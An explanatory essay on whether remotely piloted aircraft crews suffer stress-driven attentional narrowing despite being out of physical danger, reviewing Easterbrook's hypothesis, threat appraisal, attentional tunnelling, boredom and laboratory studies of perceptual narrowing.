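# Do remote weapon operators lose attention to threat when they are in no danger themselves?

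## What attentional narrowing is and why remote operators are a test of it

Attentional narrowing happens when people under stress keep up their main task but miss other information they would have noticed when calm. The usual explanation involves arousal, or bodily activation. *Motivation Matters*, a paper on emotion and memory, describes arousal as ranging from calm relaxation to excitement and tension, with heart rate and skin conductance among its measures.

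In war, someone may miss the very information that would have stopped an attack, such as a child near the target or a doubtful voice on the radio. Unlike a soldier under fire, the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft (RPA), such as the American MQ-1 Predator or MQ-9 Reaper, has no obvious reason to be aroused. It works in a ground station, often thousands of kilometres from the fighting, and in *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues put the physical risk to such crews at little to none. Does a crew's attention narrow anyway, as a threatened soldier's may?

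In combat, the person who makes a lethal decision is usually also at risk, but remote crews make such decisions with little physical risk to themselves. If their attention still narrows, physical danger to oneself cannot be a necessary cause. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the crews may not have been stressed.

### Easterbrook's hypothesis

The standard account comes from the psychologist James Easterbrook. Mather, Clewett and colleagues (2015), in *Norepinephrine ignites local hotspots of neuronal excitation*, trace his interest to a rough skydiving landing, after which his sense of space and time shrank and then slowly widened again. Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, generalized the idea into a hypothesis about cues, the information that can guide what a person does.

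In Easterbrook's account, emotional arousal reduces the number of cues a person uses in a task. The person first stops using peripheral cues, which Easterbrook describes as "occasionally or partially relevant", and continues to use central cues, which are immediately relevant. Performance improves if the lost cues were distractions and gets worse if the task needed them. Diamond and colleagues, in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, quote his summary: "There seems to be an optimal range of cue utilization for each task."

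Some stress may help a camera operator whose only task is to keep the crosshairs on a parked truck, because movement at the edge of the picture no longer draws the eye. If the operator must also report anyone who walks up to the truck, the same narrowing of attention could get someone killed, because the operator could miss a person approaching.

Diamond and colleagues link the hypothesis to the Yerkes-Dodson law of 1908. Yerkes and Dodson found that strong stimulation (electric shock) helped animals form easy habits, but that difficult habits formed only under weak stimulation. Later psychologists reduced this to a single inverted U, in which performance on any task peaks at moderate arousal and then falls. Diamond and colleagues think this is a misreading that has lasted fifty years. Sørensen and Barratt (2014) still present the law as a single curve in *Is threat the only modulator of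 attentional selectivity?*

On the single curve, a badly stressed weapon crew should do everything worse. On the original version, read together with Easterbrook, the crew may do the simple, central part of the job very well while losing track of the rest. So a missile landing exactly where the crew aimed it is poor evidence that the crew was calm or saw what was near the target.

The "peripheral" things that people miss under stress may be those that matter less to their task, rather than those at the edge of the screen. Some early work suggests that position is what counts. *Motivation Matters* cites a 1950s experiment in which Callaway and Dembo gave people stress hormones and found that they responded less to things outside their central line of vision. But position and importance usually go together, so the more interesting experiments separate the two. *Cognitive tunneling* (1983) reports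 one that put the main task at the edge of the visual field. High-school volunteers made visual discriminations there, either alone or in front of an audience that was judging them, while the researchers checked their arousal by pulse rate. If stress shrinks the visual field itself, the audience should have harmed performance. The results partly supported the other prediction, that people under stress can attend to a main task at the edge of vision with no loss. This is one small study with a hedged result, but it does favour reading "tunnel vision" as an effect on attention rather than eyesight.

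Mather and colleagues go further, arguing that arousal strengthens whatever already has priority, either because it stands out or because it serves a goal, and weakens everything else. Arousal has no fixed preference for the centre of a scene or for emotional things over neutral ones. They describe an experiment in which Sutherland and Mather played people an emotionally negative or neutral sound, then briefly showed them an array of letters, some dark and easy to see, others pale. After the negative sounds, people reported more of the dark letters and fewer of the pale ones. For an RPA crew, this means that a person in the middle of the picture can be a peripheral cue if the task is to hold a laser on the vehicle beside them. A radio warning, which does not appear on the screen, can also be peripheral.

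Davis, Hogan and Hart (2024), in *Myths of trauma memory*, accept that emotion goes with narrower attention, but they argue that it is hard to predict what attention will narrow to. Witnesses to an armed crime often look at the weapon and remember the face poorly, while victims of assault sometimes recall the wallpaper. They are writing about memory in court, but the same difficulty applies to studies of remote operators. If researchers decide afterwards that the central cues were the ones people noticed, no result could disprove the hypothesis. A fair test has to fix the main and secondary tasks beforehand.

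### Recognising it

In an invented example, a calm operator follows a moving target and notices 4 of 5 secondary events, such as a second vehicle arriving or a change in a radio call sign. Under stress, the same operator follows the target equally well but notices only 2 of the 5. This pattern is attentional narrowing, because only the secondary task has suffered. If tracking had also become worse, "general impairment" would be the better description, because there would be no sign that attention had moved from one part of the job to another.

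Even in this simple case, a real study would need many events or many operators, because an operator who catches 80 per cent of events on average would still catch two or fewer out of five about 6 per cent of the time by chance. The tracking task also has to be hard enough for a decline to show, because equal scores mean very little if everyone gets full marks.

Timing can also help distinguish narrowing from the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during long, uneventful monitoring. If an operator watching an empty road catches most events in the first half-hour but few in the fifth hour, boredom or fatigue may explain the decline without stress. Narrowing should appear when arousal rises, which for a weapon crew is probably in the minutes around an attack.

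An operator can also notice a cue but discount it, for example by seeing a small figure, saying so aloud and then arguing that it must be an adult. This is closer to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, than to attentional narrowing. The outcome on the ground may be the same, but a brighter display would help only when nobody noticed the cue.

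### What "threat-driven" can mean

People who say that threat drives narrowing may mean any of three things.

They may mean that real danger causes attentional narrowing. An RPA crew is safe, so on this view its attention should not narrow for that reason.

Those who attribute narrowing to danger may mean believed danger. If so, someone who is safe but thinks otherwise would miss peripheral cues, and someone in danger without knowing it would not. A later section describes a simulated dive that separates believed danger from actual danger. RPA crews know that they are safe, so this view also predicts no narrowing in them.

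Or they may mean that a threat to anything the person values can cause narrowing. A crew member may fear for friendly soldiers on the screen (a vicarious threat), or may dread falling short of their own or a commander's standard (a self-evaluation threat). Only on this reading can threat narrow the attention of a person in a safe room. Anybody who does important work has something to lose, so this reading could apply to all of them unless it also requires threat appraisal, a person's judgement that something they value is at risk and may be beyond their power to protect. An operator who cares a great deal about the soldiers below, but is confident of getting them out, has not made that judgement.

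Sources disagree about what Easterbrook thought causes attention to narrow. Davis and colleagues say he took arousal to be the cause. Sørensen and Barratt say he named the drive or motivation to withdraw, and that arousal is the common interpretation. A drive to withdraw is a much more plausible cause in a soldier under fire than in a remote crew, which has nothing to withdraw from.

Attentional tunnelling, unlike narrowing, needs no threat. It means staying with one display, task or goal for longer than is safe. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) reviews the conditions that produce it in aviation: the position of a head-up display, compelling three-dimensional displays, the handling of faults, and complacency brought on by automation. In 1972 the crew of an airliner became so absorbed in a landing-gear fault that nobody watched the altitude, and the aircraft flew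 into the Everglades. The crew were in danger but had not noticed it. A remote crew could fixate on a video feed in the same way while calm. To tell tunnelling from narrowing, a researcher would keep the display constant and vary the threat. If people stay fixed on the display whether or not there is a threat, the display is the likelier cause.

### The crew in the ground station

Campo, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, interviewed more than a hundred MQ-1 and MQ-9 crew members who had killed with their weapons, and he describes their job in *Distance in War*. A pilot and a sensor operator face video monitors, several maps, displays of the aircraft's condition and nearly ten means of communication. The pilot talks to the unit on the ground, collects details of the target, plans the attack, gets final permission, positions the aircraft and releases the weapon. The sensor operator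 keeps the camera on the target area and scans for people or property the strike might harm. Once the weapon is in flight, the sensor operator holds the camera on the target and, if the weapon requires it, fires the laser that helps guide it. Both watch the video, on separate screens.

Norrholm and colleagues describe a third crew member, a mission intelligence officer who coordinates communication with analysts and other agencies. They also say the sensor operator handles the "weapons controls", whereas Campo says the pilot releases the weapon. The two accounts are consistent if "weapons controls" means guiding the weapon.

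This division of labour closely resembles a laboratory test of narrowing. The sensor operator has to keep the weapon on target, which is demanding and continuous, while also watching for anyone who might walk into the picture. This secondary task matters just as much, and more information arrives by voice throughout. But long surveillance comes before the strike. Norrholm and colleagues describe a former sensor operator who had watched a man for several weeks before being ordered to strike his house. Any account of what such a crew missed has to consider the hours of watching as well as the final minutes.

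A supervisor of an autonomous weapon has a different job. The weapon can select or engage targets itself, while the supervisor monitors it and can approve, stop or override its actions. Because the supervisor has no tracking task to protect, such as holding a laser steady, it is much less obvious what their central cue would be. It might be the target the machine has just proposed, a count of engagements, or a clock. The complacency that Wickens lists is also a more natural worry for someone whose main duty is to monitor automation. Findings about RPA crews may also apply to supervisors, but the similarity of the rooms they work in is not a reason to assume so.

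### What a "yes" would require

The claim that remote operators lose attention to threat while out of danger has three parts: the operator appraises something as a threat, the operator's arousal rises, and as a result the operator misses cues relevant to the decision. Evidence for one part is often presented as if it established all three.

Campo's interviews mostly concern whether remote crews become aroused. Of everything he asked about, the safety of friendly ground forces drew the highest rates of emotional response, even though the crews had never met these soldiers. He also describes an F-16 pilot who sat in on an MQ-9 training mission and felt his heart rate rise when the friendly troops came under fire. The pilot was only observing an exercise, and he reported a feeling rather than a measurement. Still, his account suggests that arousal can rise when nobody in the room is at risk,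 though it doesn't show whether he missed anything.

Campo reports some evidence that points the other way on the last link. Twenty-two crew members described occasions when they had orders to strike, felt that something was not right, and held off or pressed for another course. They believed they had prevented unintended casualties. So crews do sometimes use awkward information under pressure. But interviews cannot count the cases in which crew members missed the warning sign altogether, because those crew members would not know there was anything to report.

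Researchers also disagree about whether arousal alone narrows attention enough to make people miss cues. Sørensen and Barratt discuss an experiment in which van Steenbergen and colleagues showed people positive and negative pictures and measured arousal by pupil widening. Both kinds of picture raised arousal, but only the negative ones made attention more selective. Van Steenbergen and colleagues concluded that arousal is necessary for the effect but not sufficient. Sørensen and Barratt doubt this, because attention became more selective in their own laboratory when they raised arousal without emotional content, by changing when people expected a display to appear. They propose that general arousal is enough to narrow attention and that threatening objects then get an extra share of it. Orehek (2009), in *The Role of Epistemic Motivation in the Link Between Arousal and Focus*, reports eight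 studies and concludes that Easterbrook's hypothesis needs serious qualification, because arousal does not always narrow focus. A ground station operator's racing pulse is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the operator's attention has narrowed.

The causal link between threat and lost attention may be the hardest part to establish. Attacks tend to bring threat, time pressure and many messages together, and a crew with ninety seconds to decide will miss some of what arrives on ten channels even if everyone is calm. To attribute the loss to threat, a study has to change the stakes while holding time and workload constant.

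## The main views on attention in operators who are out of danger

Writers on remote warfare mostly agree that crews in ground stations are physically safe, but they disagree about how safety affects attention. Some think it frees operators to wait and look again, while others think operators still have much to fear for besides their own lives. Aviation psychologists point to displays and tasks that can hold attention without fear, and some researchers worry more about the long stretches when nothing happens. Nearly all of these writers were arguing about ethics, trauma or cockpit design rather than trying to explain attentional narrowing, so readers often have to infer what their views imply about missed cues.

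### Safety protects judgement

In "Moral Predators" (2010), the philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser defends remotely piloted aircraft, arguing that it is right to keep a combatant with a just cause out of danger because that combatant owes an unjust enemy no share of the risk. He also answers critics who suggested that a pilot who kills from a desk and then goes home to dinner may suffer needless strain, or may treat the work as a video game and kill people unlawfully. According to *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), a blog post summarising the paper, Strawser replies that a pilot in no personal danger is less tempted to break the rules of war and can evaluate the target before firing. He adds that a team of officers and human rights lawyers could "oversee every single lethal decision".

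The argument is strongest when it concerns the danger of waiting. Suppose a soldier sees a man fifty metres away holding something long and thin. If it is a shovel, waiting does no harm, but if it is a rifle, waiting may get the soldier killed, so even a small chance of a rifle is a reason to shoot early. A crew in a ground station can see the same image and be just as unsure, but it lacks that reason because waiting risks only the loss of the target or, at worst, the aircraft.

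This argument is about incentives, and it would hold even if fear had no effect on what people see. The claim that fear damages perception itself, so that an operator who isn't afraid will notice more, matters more for narrowing. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, makes both claims in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), but about robots. A machine need not have self-preservation as "a foremost drive", so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. Its designers can also leave out the emotions that affect human soldiers and "cloud their judgment".

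Arkin adds that a robot need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress distort or neglect information that contradicts what they already believe. He cites it as a suspected factor in the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The term covers both cue loss, in which a person never notices the contradictory information, and confirmation bias.

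Arkin's point about self-preservation applies to the crew in a ground station, whose own lives are not at risk, but the rest of his argument mostly does not. Remote operators can still get angry or frustrated, and they can still cling to a mistaken belief about who is on the screen. Arkin also does not think distance improves human judgement. He writes that bombing Afghanistan and Iraq from Nevada enables "numbed killing", and that distance detaches people from the consequences of using their weapons. It would therefore be a mistake to cite him in support of the view that remote pilots are calm and careful. He is cautious even about robots, calling his laboratory's work very preliminary and saying it is too early to tell whether it will succeed.

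If operators can become numb, as he worries, their calm is also harder to interpret. An operator whose heart rate stays low during an attack may be thinking clearly, as Strawser would hope, or may not care much about the people below.

Officials have defended remote crews on other grounds. According to a British document quoted by AINonline (2014), Reaper crews usually watch a target area for a significant period, which allows them to "assess target validity" and the likely harm to civilians. Ben Emmerson, then a United Nations special rapporteur, agreed that this could reduce the risk to civilians. But the benefit comes from the time spent watching rather than from the absence of fear, so a crewed aircraft that could circle for as long without being driven away would share it.

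Watching a target for a long time does not guarantee that a crew will avoid killing civilians either. The Ministry of Defence told AINonline that it knew of one British Reaper strike that had killed civilians, an attack on two pickup trucks in Afghanistan on 25 March 2011 in which two insurgents and four civilians died. An investigation by the NATO-led force concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. That does not establish whether there were any signs of the civilians that the crew could have noticed.

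### Threat lies in appraisal

Other writers accept that remote crews are safe but deny that they are therefore unthreatened. The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman supplied the theory of threat appraisal in *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984), which divides appraisal into two judgements: whether anything the person values is at stake (primary appraisal) and what the person can do about it (secondary appraisal). A demand that threatens one person may be a challenge to another who expects to cope, and perhaps to gain something. An operator in Nevada who fears for something they value could therefore feel more threatened than a confident soldier under fire.

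Danger to comrades is the most obvious candidate for what keeps a safe operator attentive to threat. Dave Blair, who flew gunships over Iraq before he flew the Predator, and Karen House, who counselled Predator and Reaper crews, write in *Avengers in Wrath* (2017) that a crew supporting troops in a firefight can hear the emotion in a comrade's voice, and often the shooting in the background. They describe the remote crew's choice as "kill or someone else will be killed", rather than the kill-or-be-killed choice that soldiers on the ground face.

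This is a serious problem for the argument about the risk of waiting. If there is a friendly patrol near the man with the shovel, waiting becomes dangerous again, though for the patrol rather than the operator. Strawser's argument works best when a crew is watching one man on an empty road, and less well when many people are radioing for help.

Blair and House think crews can also become attached to the people they are about to kill. They call this "cognitive combat intimacy" and attribute it to the clarity of the camera picture (sensor resolution) and the length of observation (dwell time). A clear picture shows the target as a person with clothes, errands and children, and long observation gives the crew time to absorb this. A Reaper crew is most like a sniper in this respect. An artilleryman firing at a map square has little of either, although he may be much closer to his victims than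 a Reaper crew is. Blair and House think the intensity of the action and the tie to comrades matter more than dwell time when a crew has only just arrived to help troops in contact.

Peter Lee, who studies remote air operations at the University of Portsmouth, calls a similar idea *The Distance Paradox*. He argues that for most of the history of air warfare, airmen became more psychologically distant from their victims as they moved physically further away. In January 1918 the British pilot James McCudden shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards. Second World War bomber crews flew as high as 25,000 feet and could not see individuals, and by 2003 British aircraft had a cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres. The Reaper broke this pattern because its crews are further away than any earlier crews, yet at maximum zoom they see their targets about as closely as McCudden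 saw his. Lee therefore finds that they are physically safe but experience "emotional intimacy and psychological threat".

One of his examples closely fits the definition of threat appraisal, although the operator was in no danger. A sensor operator he calls Simmo spent three days helping on a school outdoor trip. Eighteen hours after getting home, he was at work watching someone behead a prisoner and "being powerless to do anything about it".

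An operator may also worry about conscience and career. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* treats remote operators as potential victims of their own violence, because they may come to judge that they have betrayed a deep belief about how a good person behaves. British authorities also review every weapon release by a remotely piloted aircraft, according to *Remotely piloted aircraft report*, an account of a parliamentary inquiry. Strawser values such oversight as a protection against bad decisions. An operator who expects to defend a decision in front of lawyers may find the oversight protective, frightening or both.

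Wayne Chappelle, a US Air Force psychologist, is the clearest source for the view that arousal can occur without personal danger. In Live Science's *Drone Wars*, he said operators "experience real and visceral reactions, like elevated heart rate and adrenaline", although "their own personal lives aren't at risk". In The Conversation's *Killing with drones is not easy*, a pilot who had killed from both conventional aircraft and the Reaper described a dry mouth and a sick feeling, and said, "The body's reactions are the same". James Arbuthnot, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, also said British crews had "a strong sense of connection" to life-and-death decisions. If they are right, the numbed operator Arkin describes is at least not typical.

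None of this shows that aroused operators miss things. Chappelle also says they have a "heightened level of awareness and vigilance", which sounds like an improvement in attention. Much of what Lee, Blair and House describe is distress after the missile has landed, which can't explain why a crew missed an earlier cue. Inferring narrowed attention from appraisal also requires Easterbrook's hypothesis that arousal reduces the range of cues people use.

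Blair and House don't claim that danger to others affects people exactly as danger to oneself does. Their model leaves out the effect of mutual risk on the brain, which they call "a significant omission". They also allow that crews may not always be safe. They mention Islamic State kill lists aimed at drone personnel, although they regard terrorists hunting down pilots as fiction for now. An operator who took such a list seriously would have a personal threat to appraise.

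### A demanding task can narrow attention by itself

Aviation psychologists can explain missed cues by attentional tunnelling, which means staying too long with one display, diagnosis or goal. In their 2009 paper on the subject, Christopher Wickens and Amy Alexander judge how long is too long by the expected harm of neglecting everything else. That depends on how likely a neglected event is and how much harm would follow if nobody noticed it.

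A sensor operator has more frequent reason to watch the crosshairs than the rest of the picture. If the crosshairs slip while a laser-guided missile is in the air, the missile can go off target, and the operator sees the result within moments. A person walking into the picture matters just as much but may be rare. Suppose it happens in one attack out of 200, an invented figure. In the other 199, the operator loses nothing by staring at the crosshairs, so the habit is often rewarded and rarely corrected before the one attack in which it kills somebody. The habit can form without the operator ever feeling afraid.

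Tracking the target also takes mental effort. Blair and House imagine a sensor operator thinking, "If I were him, I would sprint when I hear this missile", and shifting the crosshairs in anticipation. They offer this as an example of empathy, but it equally describes a task that could leave the operator little attention for a radio call.

Tunnelling can also mean fixating on a diagnosis. A crew that has decided the men on the screen are fighters may keep looking for weapons and stop checking the part of the picture that could prove the crew wrong.

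The French human-factors researcher Frédéric Dehais argues that operators who are too absorbed in a failing plan to notice warnings may miss an additional warning too. He has proposed briefly removing the display that holds their attention and showing the neglected information in its place. This might also help frightened operators, so its success would not prove that the operators were unafraid. But anyone who thinks absorption is the cause has a reason to redesign the display before trying to calm the crew.

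A remark by Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives this view some indirect support. She told Live Science, "Whether you're 5,000 miles away or 5 miles up, there aren't huge differences", because she had also seen everything through cameras and screens when she flew the F-18. She was responding to the charge that distance desensitises pilots, not discussing missed cues. But if aircrew in the air and on the ground look at much the same displays, any effect the displays have on attention should occur in both groups.

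Researchers who blame absorption for a missed event need to show that the event was on a display or in the operator's headset. When a camera is zoomed in on a doorway, the operator can't notice events in the street unless another screen shows them. Losing that information could be deadly, but it isn't cue loss, because the cue was never available.

### Most of the time, too little happens

The arguments so far are mainly about attacks, but remote crews spend far more of their working time watching. Cummings and Anthony Tvaryanas, a US Air Force physician, have both studied how boredom and fatigue affect people who operate unmanned aircraft. They focus on low rather than high arousal, when an operator has too little stimulation to keep watching properly.

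CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says in its advice for remote units that personnel must be able to "switch on" for "hours of tedious surveillance or moments of crisis actions", and that many missions are "routine, even boring". It also warns that lack of sleep can quickly lead to fatal errors. Slim, a retired sensor operator who spoke to Live Science under his call sign, spent 10 to 12 hours a day in front of monitors in a cool, dark room, where it would be easy to stop paying attention.

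A crew builds up its picture of a target over those hours. If a child enters a house at four in the morning and a drowsy operator doesn't notice, everyone may later believe that the house holds only adult men. By the time of the strike, the crew could be fully alert and notice everything on the screen, but they wouldn't see the child, who would already be indoors. An investigator who examined only the last few minutes before the strike would find nothing wrong with the crew's attention.

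Boredom should also produce a different pattern of misses from narrowing, because a bored operator may miss the main thing too, such as the target leaving by the back door. Long shifts tend to cause both boredom and fatigue, though a tired operator isn't necessarily bored. To attribute lapses to boredom, researchers would have to separate the two, for instance by comparing rested operators on quiet and busy watches.

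CREST thinks too little arousal is only part of the problem. It also recommends slow, controlled "tactical breathing" to keep heart rate and bodily arousal from rising too high for clear thinking. That advice makes sense only if remote operators sometimes become too aroused, as Chappelle's description suggests.

### Which views can be true together

Blair and House retell a case in which two of these views seem to hold for the same man. A pilot, himself a parent, waited for hours until his target, a father, had walked far enough from his child for a clean shot. Nobody was shooting at the pilot, so he had time to use his judgement and spare the child. The child then went back to his father's body and tried to put the pieces together. Although the pilot had been in no danger, he was so distressed that he asked for another crew to replace him.

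However, the case involved no friendly troops, and nobody died because he waited. The safety and appraisal views therefore conflict only if someone who holds the safety view also claims that a crew in no personal danger has nothing to fear. Strawser can argue that remote pilots have one less reason to shoot early without making that claim.

Boredom is compatible with either view because it occurs mostly outside attacks. The same operator can miss one cue six hours into a shift because of boredom and another during an attack because of fear. Proof that attention narrows during attacks would not refute someone who calls boredom the usual hazard, because that claim is about how often each problem occurs.

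Absorption and threat are the hardest to separate. Both can make an operator keep the crosshairs steady while missing a person at the edge of the picture, and they may well act together, with fear further narrowing attention that the task has already narrowed. To separate them, the last column of the table describes a case in which the operator learns that the troops are in danger but the displays, messages and deadline stay the same. This rarely happens in a real attack. The entries are inferences from the arguments, and the one for appraisal also depends on Easterbrook's hypothesis.

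| View | Arousal during a strike | Cue loss | Effect of adding danger to friendly troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protects judgement | Low, because the operator is in no personal danger | Less than in a crew under fire doing the same task | Little change in what the operator notices, although waiting now has a price |
| Threat lies in appraisal | High if the operator fears for something they value and doubts they can protect it | The operator keeps up the main task and misses peripheral cues | Higher arousal and more missed peripheral cues, unless the operator is confident of protecting the troops |
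| A demanding task absorbs attention | High or low, since arousal is not the cause | The operator misses cues outside the absorbing display, diagnosis or goal, even when calm | No change while the task stays the same |
| Boredom is the usual hazard | Low during the long watch, possibly rising at the strike | Mostly before the strike, and the operator may miss central cues too | Fewer missed cues, at least at first, because the operator becomes more alert |

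## Whether narrowing requires real danger

*Perceptual Narrowing during Simulated Pressure-Chamber Exposure* (Weltman, Smith and Egstrom, 1971) separated danger from the belief in danger. The experimenters put fifteen men in a pressure chamber and led them to believe it was simulating a dive to 60 feet. A real dive to that depth nearly triples the pressure on the body, but the pressure in the chamber never changed. The men did a central visual task while watching for peripheral signals. Fifteen controls did the same tasks outside the chamber.

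The men in the chamber were more anxious than the controls and had faster heart rates. They performed the central task just as accurately, though more slowly, and detected far fewer of the peripheral signals. Apart from the slower responses, these results fit the definition of attentional narrowing. The slowing is a reason for some caution, because it suggests that the central task had also become harder. The men may have stayed accurate by spending time on that task that they would otherwise have spent on the periphery.

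Nobody in the chamber was in danger, so narrowing does not require real danger. Pressure can't have caused the misses, as it might on an actual dive, where compressed air can dull a diver's thinking. The result also avoids a problem that Davis and colleagues describe in research on emotional events. A horrifying sight can both draw the eye and cause the emotion, so researchers may wrongly credit the emotion with narrowing attention. The men in the chamber had nothing frightening to stare at, because pressure is invisible.

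The experiment is weaker evidence about remote crews, because these men believed they were at risk of physical harm and a Reaper crew does not. The result is equally consistent with the view that narrowing requires people to believe they are in danger themselves and the view that a threat to anything they value is enough.

The control group also sat outside the pressure chamber. Sitting in a closed chamber could make a person anxious or distracted, whatever they believed about the dive. A third group, seated in the chamber but told that the pressure would stay constant, would have helped separate the effect of the chamber from the effect of the belief. If that group had missed as many peripheral signals as the group that believed it was diving, the chamber would be a likelier cause than the imagined dive.

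Weltman and Egstrom studied people facing a real hazard in *Perceptual Narrowing in Novice Divers* (1966), and only some of the divers showed narrowing. Herschel Leibowitz, a psychologist who reviewed research on peripheral detection for the National Research Council's *Visual Search* (1973), omitted that detail when he wrote that novice divers attend less well to peripheral stimuli in a stressful situation. If four divers in ten missed half of the signals they would normally catch, and the other six missed none, the average number of signals caught would fall by a fifth, although no individual diver's number would fall by a fifth.

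Lazarus and Folkman's appraisal theory would predict such differences, since one beginner may see deep water as a threat and another as a challenge. Differences in skill could explain them equally well, because a beginner who still has to think about breathing has less attention to spare. On either explanation, real danger alone isn't enough to narrow attention.

### People who know they are safe

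Virtual reality can put people in a position closer to that of a remote crew. Someone standing at the edge of a virtual drop knows there is a floor underfoot but may still be frightened.

Cong, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic feedback as affective amplifier*, tested twenty men who said they were afraid of heights. Each man completed four conditions a week apart, which were a neutral condition, one on the ground, one on a stationary platform and one on a shaking platform. The researchers recorded brain activity, bodily arousal and eye movements, and scored the men's speed and accuracy on a task with nine lights. They report that heightened fear affected cognitive performance. But a shaking platform also upsets a person's balance, which could reduce speed and accuracy even without fear.

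Parsons and colleagues describe a more military version in *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control*. People travelled along a desert road in a simulated Humvee, passing through quiet zones and zones with gunfire, explosions and shouting, while a Stroop test appeared on the windshield. In this test people name the colour of a word's letters while ignoring the word itself, which may name a different colour. Heart rate, skin conductance and breathing all showed more arousal in the violent zones, and the level of threat affected the test scores. But gunfire is loud, and equally loud but harmless noise, such as roadworks, might have affected the scores too.

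These experiments weaken the claim that a person must believe in a danger before it can affect their performance. They are weaker evidence of narrowing, because a Stroop score doesn't measure whether someone has kept up a main task at the expense of a secondary one. *Threat-induced prosocial behavior* found that people responded faster when a partner might receive an electric shock, but this doesn't show such a trade-off either.

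### Heat, effort and practice

Heat that threatens nobody can also make people miss peripheral signals. In *The Restriction of Peripheral Vision during Exposure to Hot and Humid Conditions* (1958), Bursill had people do a central tracking task and respond to signals in the periphery. They missed more of these signals in the heat, but not when Bursill made the central task easier.

In Bursill's experiment, heat made people miss more peripheral signals only when the central task was demanding. If heat had simply impaired their eyesight, they would have missed more during the easier task too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in a cool room people catch 18 of 20 peripheral signals during an easy central task and 16 during a hard one. If heat made them miss two more signals in either task, they would catch 16 and 14 in a hot room. Bursill's pattern is more like 18 and 10.

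A likely explanation is that people have limited attention and give it to the main task first. Heat uses some of it up, or makes the same work require more. An easy main task still leaves enough attention for the periphery, but a hard one leaves little to spare. Worry could use up attention in the same way, which would explain why task load and stress seem to act together. Even mild anxiety may make an operator who is guiding a missile miss things in the periphery, while a frightened operator with little to do may notice everything.

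Load can reduce peripheral detection even without stress. Leibowitz and Appelle asked people in a dark room to look at a central light and report other lights at various angles from it. In some sessions the central light kept going out, and people had to press a button to relight it. Because of this added task, a light in the near periphery had to be roughly two to ten times brighter before they could detect it. Leibowitz also cites a 1952 experiment by Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin in which incentives improved people's tracking, but their detection of peripheral stimuli got worse.

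Leibowitz's group then tested people under much greater physical strain and found no loss. Eight people spent eight-hour days in a chamber at 105°F (about 41°C), walking on a treadmill in 20-minute spells and losing up to 5 per cent of their body weight. As they walked, they responded to a central light about six times a minute and to a peripheral one about every 40 seconds. More than 7,000 reaction times showed no effect of the strain on either task. At the end of the day the experimenters made the treadmill steeper and faster until the walkers were near collapse, with their hearts at their maximum rate (about 200 beats a minute in a young adult), but their reaction times still didn't change.

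This result counts against the idea that a racing heart is enough to narrow attention. It doesn't contradict Bursill, because six central lights a minute is a light load, and exercise may lack whatever feature of fear narrows attention. Leibowitz attributed the result to practice and motivation, since the walkers knew the task well and welcomed it as a break from the monotony of the treadmill. He also noted that his group had not tested emotional stress over a very wide range.

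He had good reason to credit practice. One of his students, Abernethy, repeated the experiment with the central light, but told people whenever they missed a peripheral light and then showed it again more brightly. By the fifth session they could detect lights about a hundred times dimmer than at first, and their performance on the central task had not changed. An experienced sensor operator may therefore notice peripheral cues that a laboratory beginner would miss. But Abernethy's participants improved while being told about every miss, and a crew may never learn that it failed to notice a bystander.

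Long, dull work can produce a similar pattern. In a driving simulator, Olsen had five people steer and report peripheral stimuli for between six and a half and nine and a half hours without a break. Performance on both tasks dropped at times, and the peripheral task suffered more. *High task demand in dual-target paradigm redirects experimentally increased anxiety* (Stanković, Allenmark and Shi, 2024) cites another study of monotonous driving, in which people who were less alert, but not anxious, became worse at detecting peripheral stimuli than central ones. So a crew that, ten hours into a shift, tracks its target well but misses people nearby may simply be tired.

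### Narrower or more distractible?

Many psychologists who study anxiety would expect anxious operators to become distractible rather than narrow their attention. According to attentional control theory, anxiety weakens people's control over where they direct their attention, so things that stand out distract them more easily. If something flashed in the corner of the screen, a distractible operator would look away from the crosshairs, while one with narrowed attention might not notice the flash.

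The theory also holds that anxiety reduces people's accuracy less than it increases the time and effort they need. *Context-specific allocation of attentional control in anxiety and uncontrollability* cites a large meta-analysis that supports this, particularly for tasks in which people have to suppress a response or switch between activities. The men in Weltman's chamber, who were slow but accurate at the central task, fit this part of the theory well. Their missed peripheral signals are harder to explain with the theory, since a distractible person ought to notice such signals.

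Much of the newer evidence comes from experiments in which participants do a task knowing that they may get an electric shock at an unpredictable moment. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition* compares the anxiety this causes with anxiety disorders and finds that both promote the avoidance of harm, from perception through to learning. Wachtel reviewed earlier work in *Conceptions of broad and narrow attention* (1967) and used the threat of shock in his own study in 1968. The shocks are unpleasant rather than dangerous, but they threaten the participant's own body.

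Kim, Lee and Anderson (2020), in *The influence of threat on the efficiency of goal-directed attentional control*, describe findings that the distractibility view doesn't easily explain. Anxiety consistently makes people more likely to look at physically conspicuous things, such as a red shape among green ones, but under threat people became less likely to look at things they had learned to associate with a reward. If threat simply weakened control, both kinds of distraction should have increased. The result makes more sense if arousal strengthens whatever already has priority, as Mather and colleagues argue, and threat lowers the priority of rewards. An anxious operator might then be more distracted by an explosion and more likely to miss a faint figure in a doorway.

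Eye movements provide some evidence of narrowing. In *Centralized gaze as an adaptive component of defensive states in humans* (Merscher, Tovote and colleagues, 2022), fifty people looked at pictures of natural scenes. On each trial they expected either no shock, a shock they couldn't avoid, or one they could avoid by responding quickly. The threat of a shock drew their gaze towards the centre of the picture, and more so when they could avoid it. When fifty other people did a version with rewards instead of shocks, their exploration of the pictures did not narrow overall.

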